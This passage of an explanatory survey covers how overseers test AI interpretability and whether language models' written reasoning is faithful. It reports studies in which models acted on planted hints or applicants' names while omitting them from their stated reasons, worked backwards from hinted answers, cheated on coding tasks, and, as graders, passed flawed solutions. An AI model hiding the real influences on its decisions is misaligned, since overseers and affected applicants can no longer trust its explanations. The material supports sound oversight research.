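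With real photographs, nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the label. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore built a test in which they set the rule themselves. The task is to sort cartoon robots into two invented types, "Glorps" and "Drents", according to body parts such as the shape of the feet. An ordinary network was right 88 percent of the time. The standard concept bottleneck model did as follows, depending on where its concepts came from:

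| Source of the concepts | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A list people might draw up from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with labels from a vision-language model | 71.9% | 53.6% |

Only the model with the right concepts overtook the ordinary network. The list drawn from a sample included six kinds of foot, but 40 percent of the test robots had other kinds. Correcting the listed concepts could not show whether those feet were pointed or flat, so even with every concept corrected, the model was right about only 77 percent of these robots, compared with 92 percent of the others. Three more complex designs, which can pass on information from outside the list, did not overtake the ordinary network with this list either.

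With machine-made labels, correcting every concept left the models barely better than guessing. To find out why, the researchers rounded each of the models' own concept predictions to yes or no. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the corrections, even though rounding fixed no errors. The models had evidently been using information in the exact values, which any correction destroyed.

An overseer could easily use this check, which rounds the concept values and counts how many answers change, because it requires no concept labels. If many answers change, a list of concepts marked "present" or "absent" leaves out much of what decides the label. That doesn't prove a spurious cue has leaked, because a value of 0.6 may reflect real doubt about the concept.

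The benefit of corrections also depends on who makes them. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80 percent of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections recovered 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model's only 11 percent. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

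The same concept shows how an overseer's rules can do harm. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but mistaken rule that having knees must never count against one of the types, which in effect made the model ignore knees. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0 to 91.5 percent, and accuracy before corrections rose. But correcting every concept added only 1 or 2 points instead of about 8, because the model could no longer use the correction for knees, which was the most valuable one.

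A bottleneck can be very useful when the list of concepts is complete and the rule is known. In a second test, models checked computer-generated images of completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. They had to be right on 99 percent of the boards they answered. The concept bottleneck model could answer 80 percent of the boards without human help, compared with only 3 percent for the ordinary network.

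### A language model with a concept layer

Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some systems built on language models already follow the same design. The language model answers fixed questions about an input, and a written rule turns its answers into a decision. A lender could ask the model whether an applicant has stable employment and apply its rule to the answer. The rule would be easy to inspect, though the applicant's name could still affect the model's answer.

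Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers used language models to tag millions of passages, then grouped similar tags and named the groups. This produced 33,732 concepts. They then trained another program to label the rest of the training text.

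Steerling-8B uses these concepts as follows:

1. The main network reads the text and produces a long list of numbers, h, for each position.
2. A small network gives each named concept an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Another does the same for a much larger set of discovered concepts, uⱼ, which have no names in advance.
3. Each concept has its own learned direction, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The model multiplies each direction by its activation and adds them up.
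4. Whatever the concepts fail to reproduce is the leftover part, ε = h − Σ kᵢKᵢ − Σ uⱼUⱼ.
5. The three parts go to the output layer, which scores each possible word y with a set of weights W_y:

score(y) = (Σ kᵢKᵢ) · W_y + (Σ uⱼUⱼ) · W_y + ε · W_y

An overseer can split any word's score exactly into contributions from each concept and from the leftover part. The concept directions are part of the model throughout training, whereas researchers fit sparse autoencoders to a model that is already trained.

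The arithmetic is exact because the three parts add up to h by definition, and it would be exact for any set of directions, even random ones. The leftover part also lets through everything the concepts miss, so the layer isn't a strict bottleneck.

Training has to make the split meaningful. It pushes the named concepts to match the labels on each passage, and the discovered concepts to cover what the named ones miss without duplicating them. It also randomly drops the leftover part so that the model learns not to depend on it. To limit leakage, the model often uses the concept labels instead of its own predictions, especially early in training.

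### How much of the prediction the concepts carry

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a prediction by the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring their signs:

share = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |leftover|)

For Steerling-8B, named and discovered concepts together had an average share of 0.876, leaving about 12 percent for the leftover part. Only the named concepts had meanings before training. If named concepts contribute 4.9, discovered ones 0.1 and the leftover part 1, the combined share is 0.83. Swapping the first two contributions gives the same share, but the named concepts then explain almost nothing.

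Contributions can also cancel out. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 2, and the leftover part adds 1. The share is again 0.83, but removing the leftover part would halve the word's score, from 2 to 1.

The company also reports that a language model rated how well a sample of concepts matched their names, based on the words each concept most favoured. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Training did not directly reward this match, so the rating is some evidence that the directions mean roughly what their names suggest. In smaller versions of the model, both the match and the share of the prediction that ran through concepts increased with more training.

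The concept-detection error of 0.002 is much less informative. It is an average over all the named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In tests, the labelling program assigned about eight concepts to each passage. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would also have an error of about 0.002.

Guide Labs also ran a study with people, which tested the concept names rather than the model. Participants saw words typical of passages with a given concept, and in 55 percent of cases they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated the automatically generated names about as highly as names written by other people.

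Making Steerling-8B interpretable seems to have reduced its ability only slightly. Its average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The company that built the model reported all of these results, and it has an interest in showing that the approach works.

The most serious objection is that training can make a model's concepts look right even when they are not the ones that determine its output. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender. The model's arithmetic would still correctly give that concept's effect on each word, but an overseer who reads "sports" would not learn that gender affected the output. The word ratings could miss this too, since the most favoured words might all concern sport.

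Guide Labs can steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the network's internal activations. If the output then changes as expected, the direction can influence what the model writes. But this test also doesn't establish that the model depends on the direction when nobody intervenes, as the work on parasite features showed.

Better evidence would come from switching off the discovered and leftover parts and measuring how much of the model's ability remains, or from rounding the activations of the named concepts, as in the robot test. Even if Steerling-8B passed both tests, its concept layer would not show why a concept was active, because the layer comes after the main network has processed the text. If a model recommended refusing a loan because a concept such as "financial risk" was active, the layer would show how much that concept contributed to each word,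 but not whether the applicant's debts or name had activated it. To find out, the lender would still have to change the name and run the model again.

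## Testing whether a language model's written reasoning drives its answer

Suppose the lender asks a language model for a decision and its reasons. The model recommends refusal and writes that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The lender has to infer a classifier's reasons from edits, heatmaps or internal features, whereas a language model writes its reasons out. Debts and income are both on the lender's list of accepted features, but the model might have written the same paragraph if the applicant's name had caused the recommendation. The overseer therefore has to check whether the stated reasons produced the answer before asking whether they are acceptable.

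Researchers often skip this check. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 percent of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answers. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

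### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

The most common check is a cue test, which is a counterfactual test with an extra step:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

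The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = (moved cases that acknowledge the hint) / (all moved cases)

If a hint changes 150 of 500 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 of those cases, the acknowledgment rate is 40 percent. In the other 90 cases, the model relied on the hint but gave other reasons.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option the model had picked.

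In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long thinking trace before answering. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39 percent of the time.

The largest of these studies is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the question moved 10,276 answers. Young scored these cases in two ways, which produced the following acknowledgement rates, in percent:

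| Hint | Cases | One strict judge | Keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
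| All | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The strict judge's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost double the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The rate from a cue test therefore depends on the hints and the scoring method as well as the model. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A lender could not assume that a model that reports a stolen answer key would also report the influence of a name.

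Some of the answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Models sometimes change their answers after any change to the prompt, and Young's procedure has no control for this, such as adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options, moved 186 answers, which gives a rough idea of the problem. If ordinary instability accounted for 186 of the 650 cases in the first row, the strict judge's rate for the remainder would be about 50 percent instead of 35.5. The correction would be small for the hints that moved thousands of answers.

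### Where the acknowledgement appears, and who counts it

Young also searched the thinking traces and the final answers separately for words associated with each hint. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, these words appeared in 93 percent of the thinking traces and in none of the answers. Averaged over the 12 models, they appeared in about 87.5 percent of the traces and 28.6 percent of the answers.

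Young describes this as suppression, but the explanation may be simpler. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter has no room for reasons. Keyword matching is also crude, as Young acknowledges. Either way, an overseer who sees only the final answers of such a model would miss nearly every acknowledgement.

The two scoring methods in the table count different things. The keyword stage accepts any matching phrase, so it would count a trace in which the model mentions the professor and then claims to solve the problem independently. Only traces without a match go to a panel of three language models. The strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. An overseer who wants a warning that a hint was present could reasonably use the first standard, but needs the second to find out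 whether the model reported its actual reason.

Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a third figure for the same cases. Keywords alone gave 74.4 percent.

In Young's results, the relative rankings change with the scoring method, although he considers them stable and advises caution about the absolute rates. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models under the strict judge, with 68.3 percent, and first under the other method, with 98.9 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. The expert hint goes from the second-lowest rate among the five hints to the highest. A company using these tests to choose the model with the most trustworthy reasoning could easily choose a different model depending on the scorer.

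### Changing a concept in the question

A planted hint is artificial, and a lender is more likely to worry about details that real applications contain. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender, so anyone who believed them would have expected the swap to make little difference. The explanations therefore have poor simulatability, which is how well a reader of an explanation can predict what the model would do on a changed input.

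Their method compares two numbers for each concept C in a question x. One is the concept's real effect on the answers:

effect(C) = average over changed values c′ of KL(answers to x with c′ ‖ answers to x)

KL is the divergence Yang used to compare heatmaps, applied here to how often the model gives each answer. The other number is how often the explanations cite the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its changed versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the model's answers.

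One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. One man asks for help with the measurements, and the other checks the oven. The model has to pick which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
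| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

For GPT-4o, the plain correlation across these three pairs is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model pools information from other questions to steady the estimates. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72, although its explanations also left out the men's wealth. Its score is still high because the explanations did cite the most influential concept. An overseer should therefore look at the individual concepts as well as the score.

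When the question included information about wealth, GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When that information was removed, the actions were just as ambiguous, yet GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered caution about stereotypes. Many overseers would endorse that caution, even though GPT-4o left it out of its explanation.

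On one medical licensing exam question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although it had the largest effect of any concept on the answer (0.32). They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Over 30 such questions, the three models tested scored between 0.30 and 0.50. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both sets of questions, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this ranking could be due to chance. All three models are several generations old.

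Matton and colleagues start from concepts that a language model lists for each question, whereas *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches a whole dataset for influences that the reasoning leaves out. A language model reads 30 inputs and proposes concepts that might matter, much as UNMASK proposes cues. For each concept, the method makes pairs of inputs that differ in that concept and collects the tested model's decisions. A concept counts as an unverbalised bias if it shifts decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in at most 30 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped.

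The significance test uses only the flipped pairs. If n₊ applications succeed only with the concept and n₋ only without it, then

z = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n₊ + n₋)

which is near zero when the flips go both ways equally often. In 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the flipped cases. In one pair, the model described the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by other strengths in its twin.

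With this method, Arcuschin and colleagues found shifts of roughly 1.5 to 6 points across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions). Every unverbalised gender effect favoured women, and every unverbalised race or ethnicity effect favoured minority applicants. They also found effects that nobody had listed beforehand, such as a preference for loan applications written in a formal tone. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, so the lender would still have to decide whether tone is an acceptable reason to favour an application.

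They tested the method on a model that they had secretly instructed to favour or disfavour certain concepts. The method detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 cases in which the model had stated the bias openly.

A model's decisions vary somewhat from run to run, so some pairs flip by chance. The reported size and significance of the religion effect imply roughly 350 flips, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If chance caused all 130 and an equal number in the other direction, religion caused only about a quarter of the flips. A model that cited religion every time it mattered would then have a rate of about 26 percent, which is below the 30 percent threshold, so it would still count as hiding religion's influence. The actual rate of 12.4 percent is well below 26 percent, so the finding probably holds, but the threshold is too high for weak effects.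 Running each application several times would help to separate chance flips from real ones.

The method also counts a concept as mentioned when the model brings it up only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. The concepts tested on it therefore tended to pass the check, even when they had a significant effect on its decisions. An overseer should treat falsely denying a concept's influence as worse than not mentioning the concept.

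### Measuring whether the answer depends on the text

The tests so far look for influences on the answer that the written reasoning leaves out. An overseer can also test whether the written reasoning influences the answer at all. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for this.

Causal importance compares the model's answer after the full reasoning with its answer when someone cuts the reasoning short. Let the reasoning have T tokens (words or word fragments), and let pₖ be the probability the model gives its final answer after seeing only the first k of them. Then

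causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no probabilities. With H for entropy, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

It is zero when the probabilities are equal and at most 1 bit. Suppose a model answers a four-option question and someone reveals its reasoning in four equal steps:

| Reasoning revealed | Probability of the final answer | Divergence from 0.95 (bits) |
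|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| One half | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Three quarters | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| All | 0.95 | 0 |

The average is about 0.25 bits. If the probability had been 0.95 at every step, the causal importance would have been 0, because the model's answer would have been fixed before it wrote any reasons.

Sufficiency asks whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning t, leaving t′. A second language model, the verifier, then works out the answer twice, once with the question q and once without:

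sufficiency = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. Reasoning that computes the third side as 13 and then adds 5, 12 and 13 scores 1, because the verifier can get the answer from it without seeing the question. If the reasoning only says to find the third side and add all three sides, it scores 0 because it gives the verifier no numbers to use. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, since reasoning can pass with steps missing. The measure also doesn't test whether the steps are sound.

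Both measures can mislead. Causal importance is an average over positions, so padding raises it. If the model in the table began with a preamble as long as the reasoning, and its probability stayed at 0.25 throughout the preamble, the score would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 bits, although the answer would still depend on the same steps. The measure can also be too low if the model has a second route to the answer, as with the classifier that accepted either a marker or a film border. Barez and colleagues point out that edited reasoning may also be unlike anything the model would write, so the model may be reacting partly to the odd text.

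### What happens when training rewards only the answer

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model writes reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer but not the reasoning, and training makes outputs that pass more likely.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, separately on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks in this way. Causal importance decreased on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. After this training, another small model wrote almost no reasoning on a number puzzle called futoshiki. It copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave its answer.

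To test whether the reasoning helped, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended low, the models that reasoned were about 5 points less accurate on average than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. The low scores had correctly identified tasks where the written reasoning contributed little.

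The experiment shows that rising accuracy doesn't guarantee that models use their reasoning. It doesn't show that outcome training generally makes them ignore it, since causal importance did not fall on 21 of the tasks. In a separate run on the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The models all had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Yu and colleagues also found that changes to the training could raise both causal importance and sufficiency.

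### Reasoning that omits a hint but still carries it

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even if it doesn't mention a hint that also shaped the answer. For this reason, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have concluded too much from cue tests. They see written reasoning as a compressed account of a much larger computation, so leaving out a hint may only make the account incomplete.

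They separate two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c and c_h the reasoning the model writes in each case, and p the probability it gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in p from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is the change in p from replacing the old reasoning with new reasoning that the model wrote with the hint present, while leaving the hint itself out. Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.25 with only the hint, and 0.40 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so the hint affects p mainly through the written reasoning.

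With a hint from a professor, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models tested, even though the analysis used only reasoning that did not mention the hint. In many settings, replacing such reasoning with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so the written reasoning often influenced the answers.

This is good evidence against the claim that reasoning which omits a hint is always an afterthought. It is less reassuring to an overseer who wants to know whether the hint influenced the answer. If an applicant's name leads a model to write a harsher assessment of her debts, and that assessment leads to a refusal, then the written reasoning did produce the decision, but the lender still couldn't learn from it that the name played a part.

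Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this chance reached about 90 percent at k = 16. They interpret the rise as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete, since the model can mention the hint but often doesn't. For hints hidden in tags or conveyed by marks beside the options, extra samples hardly raised the chance for the small models.

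The high figure is uncertain because, against human labels, only 36 percent of the traces that their automatic judge flagged as mentioning the hint did so. With 16 samples, even a judge that wrongly flags 5 percent of traces would wrongly flag at least one trace for 56 percent of questions. The flat results for the other hints suggest that such errors don't fully explain the high figure. Repeated sampling takes little compute and is still a reasonable precaution for an overseer, provided a person reads the traces that the judge flags.

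### Evidence from inside the model

Outputs alone can show that a hint changed an answer, but not how the model got from the hint to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another and the output. Barez and colleagues describe one case in which a Claude model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, gave a cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hinted 4, choosing 0.8 because 4/5 = 0.8. The hinted answer had therefore determined a step that appeared to lead to it.

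A case like this proves that working backwards can happen, but it doesn't show how often. Tracing a graph also takes too much effort to repeat for every decision. But an overseer who suspects the pattern can check for it with an ordinary counterfactual test. If changing the hint from 4 to 3 changed the written cosine to 0.6, the step would depend on the hint and not on the trigonometry.

The same research found a mismatch in simple addition. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a digit, as schools teach. Internally, it had partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers around that size. Because the explanation was plausible and the sum was correct, a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

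Zaman and Srivastava looked inside models for traces of hints that the written reasoning left out. They used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. Even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor, words such as "professor" and "Stanford" were among the five most likely at some layers. This often happened where the model wrote "however" or began a new numbered step, which suggests that information from the hint was available at turning points in the argument. But the hint was in the prompt, so its presence in the activations doesn't prove that the model used it. A stronger test would be to remove that information from the activations and check whether the answer changes back.

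### When the task needs the reasoning

Some researchers think these results are weak evidence about the tasks that matter most. They argue that a model can answer many exam questions without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may be a rationalisation, but on a problem too hard to solve in one pass it has to write intermediate results and then use them. Barez and colleagues present this view and accept much of it. They cite work in which a monitor caught models cheating on realistic programming tasks by reading their reasoning, and they suggest judging faithfulness task by task. The rise in causal importance on hard mathematics fits this view well.

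However, removing the reasoning may lower accuracy even if the words themselves don't matter. Some models solve more problems when they write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, because it gives them extra computation before they answer. An overseer can check for this by replacing the reasoning with filler of equal length, instead of only cutting it short.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can omit something that influenced it. A loan decision may depend on a written calculation of debts and income, while the applicant's religion affects how the model judges the result. The reasoning would have high causal importance, and only changing the sentence about religion would reveal the problem. A lender should therefore run concept tests even on tasks where the reasoning clearly matters.

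A more capable model may not need written reasoning for a task that another model can do only with it. If a lender has shown that one model's decisions depend on its written calculations, the lender would therefore have to repeat the test when it moves to a newer model, even if the new model's reasoning looks the same.

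## Judging whether the written reasoning is sound

Suppose a lender has shown that a language model's loan decisions depend on the calculations it writes out. Those calculations could still be wrong. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) gives the example of a model asked for 15 percent of 80 that writes 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but only because the wrong method and the wrong multiplication cancel out. An overseer who checked only the answer would approve it, and the same method would probably fail on the next loan application.

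### How often this happens

Advani collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were science questions (ARC), school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers whose reasoning was flawed:

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
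| ARC | 45.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| GSM8K | 44.3 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 |
| Average | 50.2 | 55.2 | 69.3 |

Language models acting as judges gave each step 1 if it was fully correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.8 and passes. Both would pass with a cut-off of 0.7, and both would fail with 0.9. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 but reports the rates only for 0.8, so it is unclear how much the rates depend on the cut-off. Averaging also weights all steps equally, so a ten-step argument with one wrong step scores 0.9 and passes even if that step is decisive.

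The rates also depend on the judges. The main text describes three judges and the three-level scale, but the appendix lists other judges and a yes-or-no question about whether the context fully supports the step. Under the yes-or-no question, a step that correctly used outside knowledge could fail.

Human experts found far fewer flaws in school mathematics than Advani's study did. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematical training look for the first error in solutions by twelve open models. On GSM8K, they found errors in 3.5 percent of the solutions with correct answers, compared with 44 to 63 percent in Advani's study. The two studies used different models, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of solutions because the experts could not agree. Those differences probably don't explain a more than tenfold gap, so Advani's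 rates for mathematics are probably too high. The rate of errors found by the experts rose steeply with difficulty, to 18.8 percent on a set of competition problems and 51.8 percent on the hardest set, Omni-MATH.

Larger and newer models seem to do better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 very hard physics questions. Of 154 correct answers, 24 had a false statement somewhere in the reasoning. In 22 of these, the mistake was harmless because the model repaired or abandoned it, it concerned a side issue, or the answer would have been the same anyway. In the other two, the argument for the answer failed. In one of them, the model correctly said that a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency, but its argument was about the amplitude, which also falls. Two in 154 is 1.3 percent,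 though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

### Planting flaws behind correct answers

Even rare flaws matter if graders cannot find them. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested graders on solutions with a valid answer but invalid reasoning (VAIR). They made 1,001 such solutions by taking sound solutions to mathematics problems and planting one of four flaws in each.

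One of the problems concerns Jeff, who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A sound solution would call the number of trucks t, write t + 2t = 60, and conclude that t = 20. The four flaws could look like this:

| Flaw | Number in the dataset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The question no longer gives the total, but the solution still uses 60. |
| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | The solution gives t = 20 before the equation that leads to it. |
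| Missing reasoning | 228 | The solution goes straight from "2t cars" to "t = 20". |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | There are 20 trucks because 20 is the only possible number. |

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 for a solution without flaws. A grade counted as accurate if it was 3 for a sound solution or lower for a flawed one. As controls, the models also solved the original problems, graded sound solutions, and graded solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. The researchers gave 195 American adults the same four tasks. The accuracies, in percent, were:

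| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | 94.7 or more | 80.8 |
| Grading sound solutions | 90.5–96.6 | 83.1 |
| Grading wrong answers with flawed reasoning | 97.4–99.9 | 80.3 |
| Grading right answers with flawed reasoning | 25.2–83.4 | 74.5 |

o1 had the lowest score in the last row. GPT-5 scored 51.6 percent, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 83.4 percent. People were 6.3 points worse at grading these solutions than at solving problems, while GPT-5 was at least 43 points worse. The models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving problems, so they did not fail for lack of effort. People took less time to grade than to solve.

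The comparison somewhat favors people. They graded only school-level problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on those. People also marked down 17 percent of the sound solutions, and a grader who marks down more solutions overall will catch more flawed ones. Averaging the accuracies on sound solutions and on VAIR solutions corrects for this tendency. By that measure, people score 79 percent, GPT-5 between 71 and 74, and Claude Fable 5 at least 87.

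### Why a right answer misleads the grader

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures partly to answer confirmation bias, in which a grader works out the answer, sees that the solution reaches the same one, and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the reasoning. *BiasScope*, a 2026 paper on language models as judges, lists much the same tendency as "fallacy-oversight bias".

In the matchbox-car problem, for example, the circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gives the number of trucks as 20 because 20 is the unique number that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks after rewriting that sentence as t + 2t = 60, solving the equation, checking that 20 + 40 = 60, and dismissing the invented principles as unnecessary. The solution had no equation, so the grader gave the student credit for a derivation the grader had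 supplied.

GPT-6 Astra's sentence does state the right condition, and 20 satisfies it. But the solution would read just as well with 21 in place of 20, and a grader would catch the mistake only by working out that 21 + 42 = 63.

A grader's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined the internal activations of four open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. They trained it only on solutions that the model had graded correctly. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right on about 89 percent of new cases of this kind, but on fewer than half of the flawed solutions that the model had accepted as sound. As the model reasoned about a flawed solution that it went on to accept, the probe's estimated probability that the solution was sound rose from about 0.5 to more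 than 0.8.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can override a model's internal representation of bad reasoning. However, the model's verdict was correct in every case used to train their first probe, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict. It would then be wrong about every solution that fooled the model, whatever else the activations contained. A second probe, whose training included solutions that had fooled the model, also did little better than chance on them, which supports their conclusion.

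Their breakdown by type of flaw is hard to reconcile with that result. GPT-oss-20B correctly graded only 22.8 percent of the shuffled solutions, but a probe classified 84.0 percent of them correctly. For this flaw at least, the model apparently contained information that its verdict did not reflect.

The patching experiment tests causes more directly. The researchers took flawed solutions that had fooled a model and made versions in which the final answer was one too high. They then copied the activations at the wrong answer into the model's run on the original solution. This changed 52 to 86 percent of the verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect", depending on the model.

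The verdicts clearly depended on the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the models would otherwise have noticed the flaws. In one example, GPT-oss-20B had accepted an empty, pompous simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was wrong. That is a sensible response to a wrong answer, but it is little evidence that the model would have noticed the flaws in the reasoning.

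Yeadon and colleagues provide better evidence that a grader can miss a flaw it is able to find when a solution's answer matches the reference answer. They asked seven models to check physics solutions with wrong answers. When told that the wrong answer was known to be correct, the models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a model identified the exact faulty step without a reference answer. The same model passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, and in two when given the true one.

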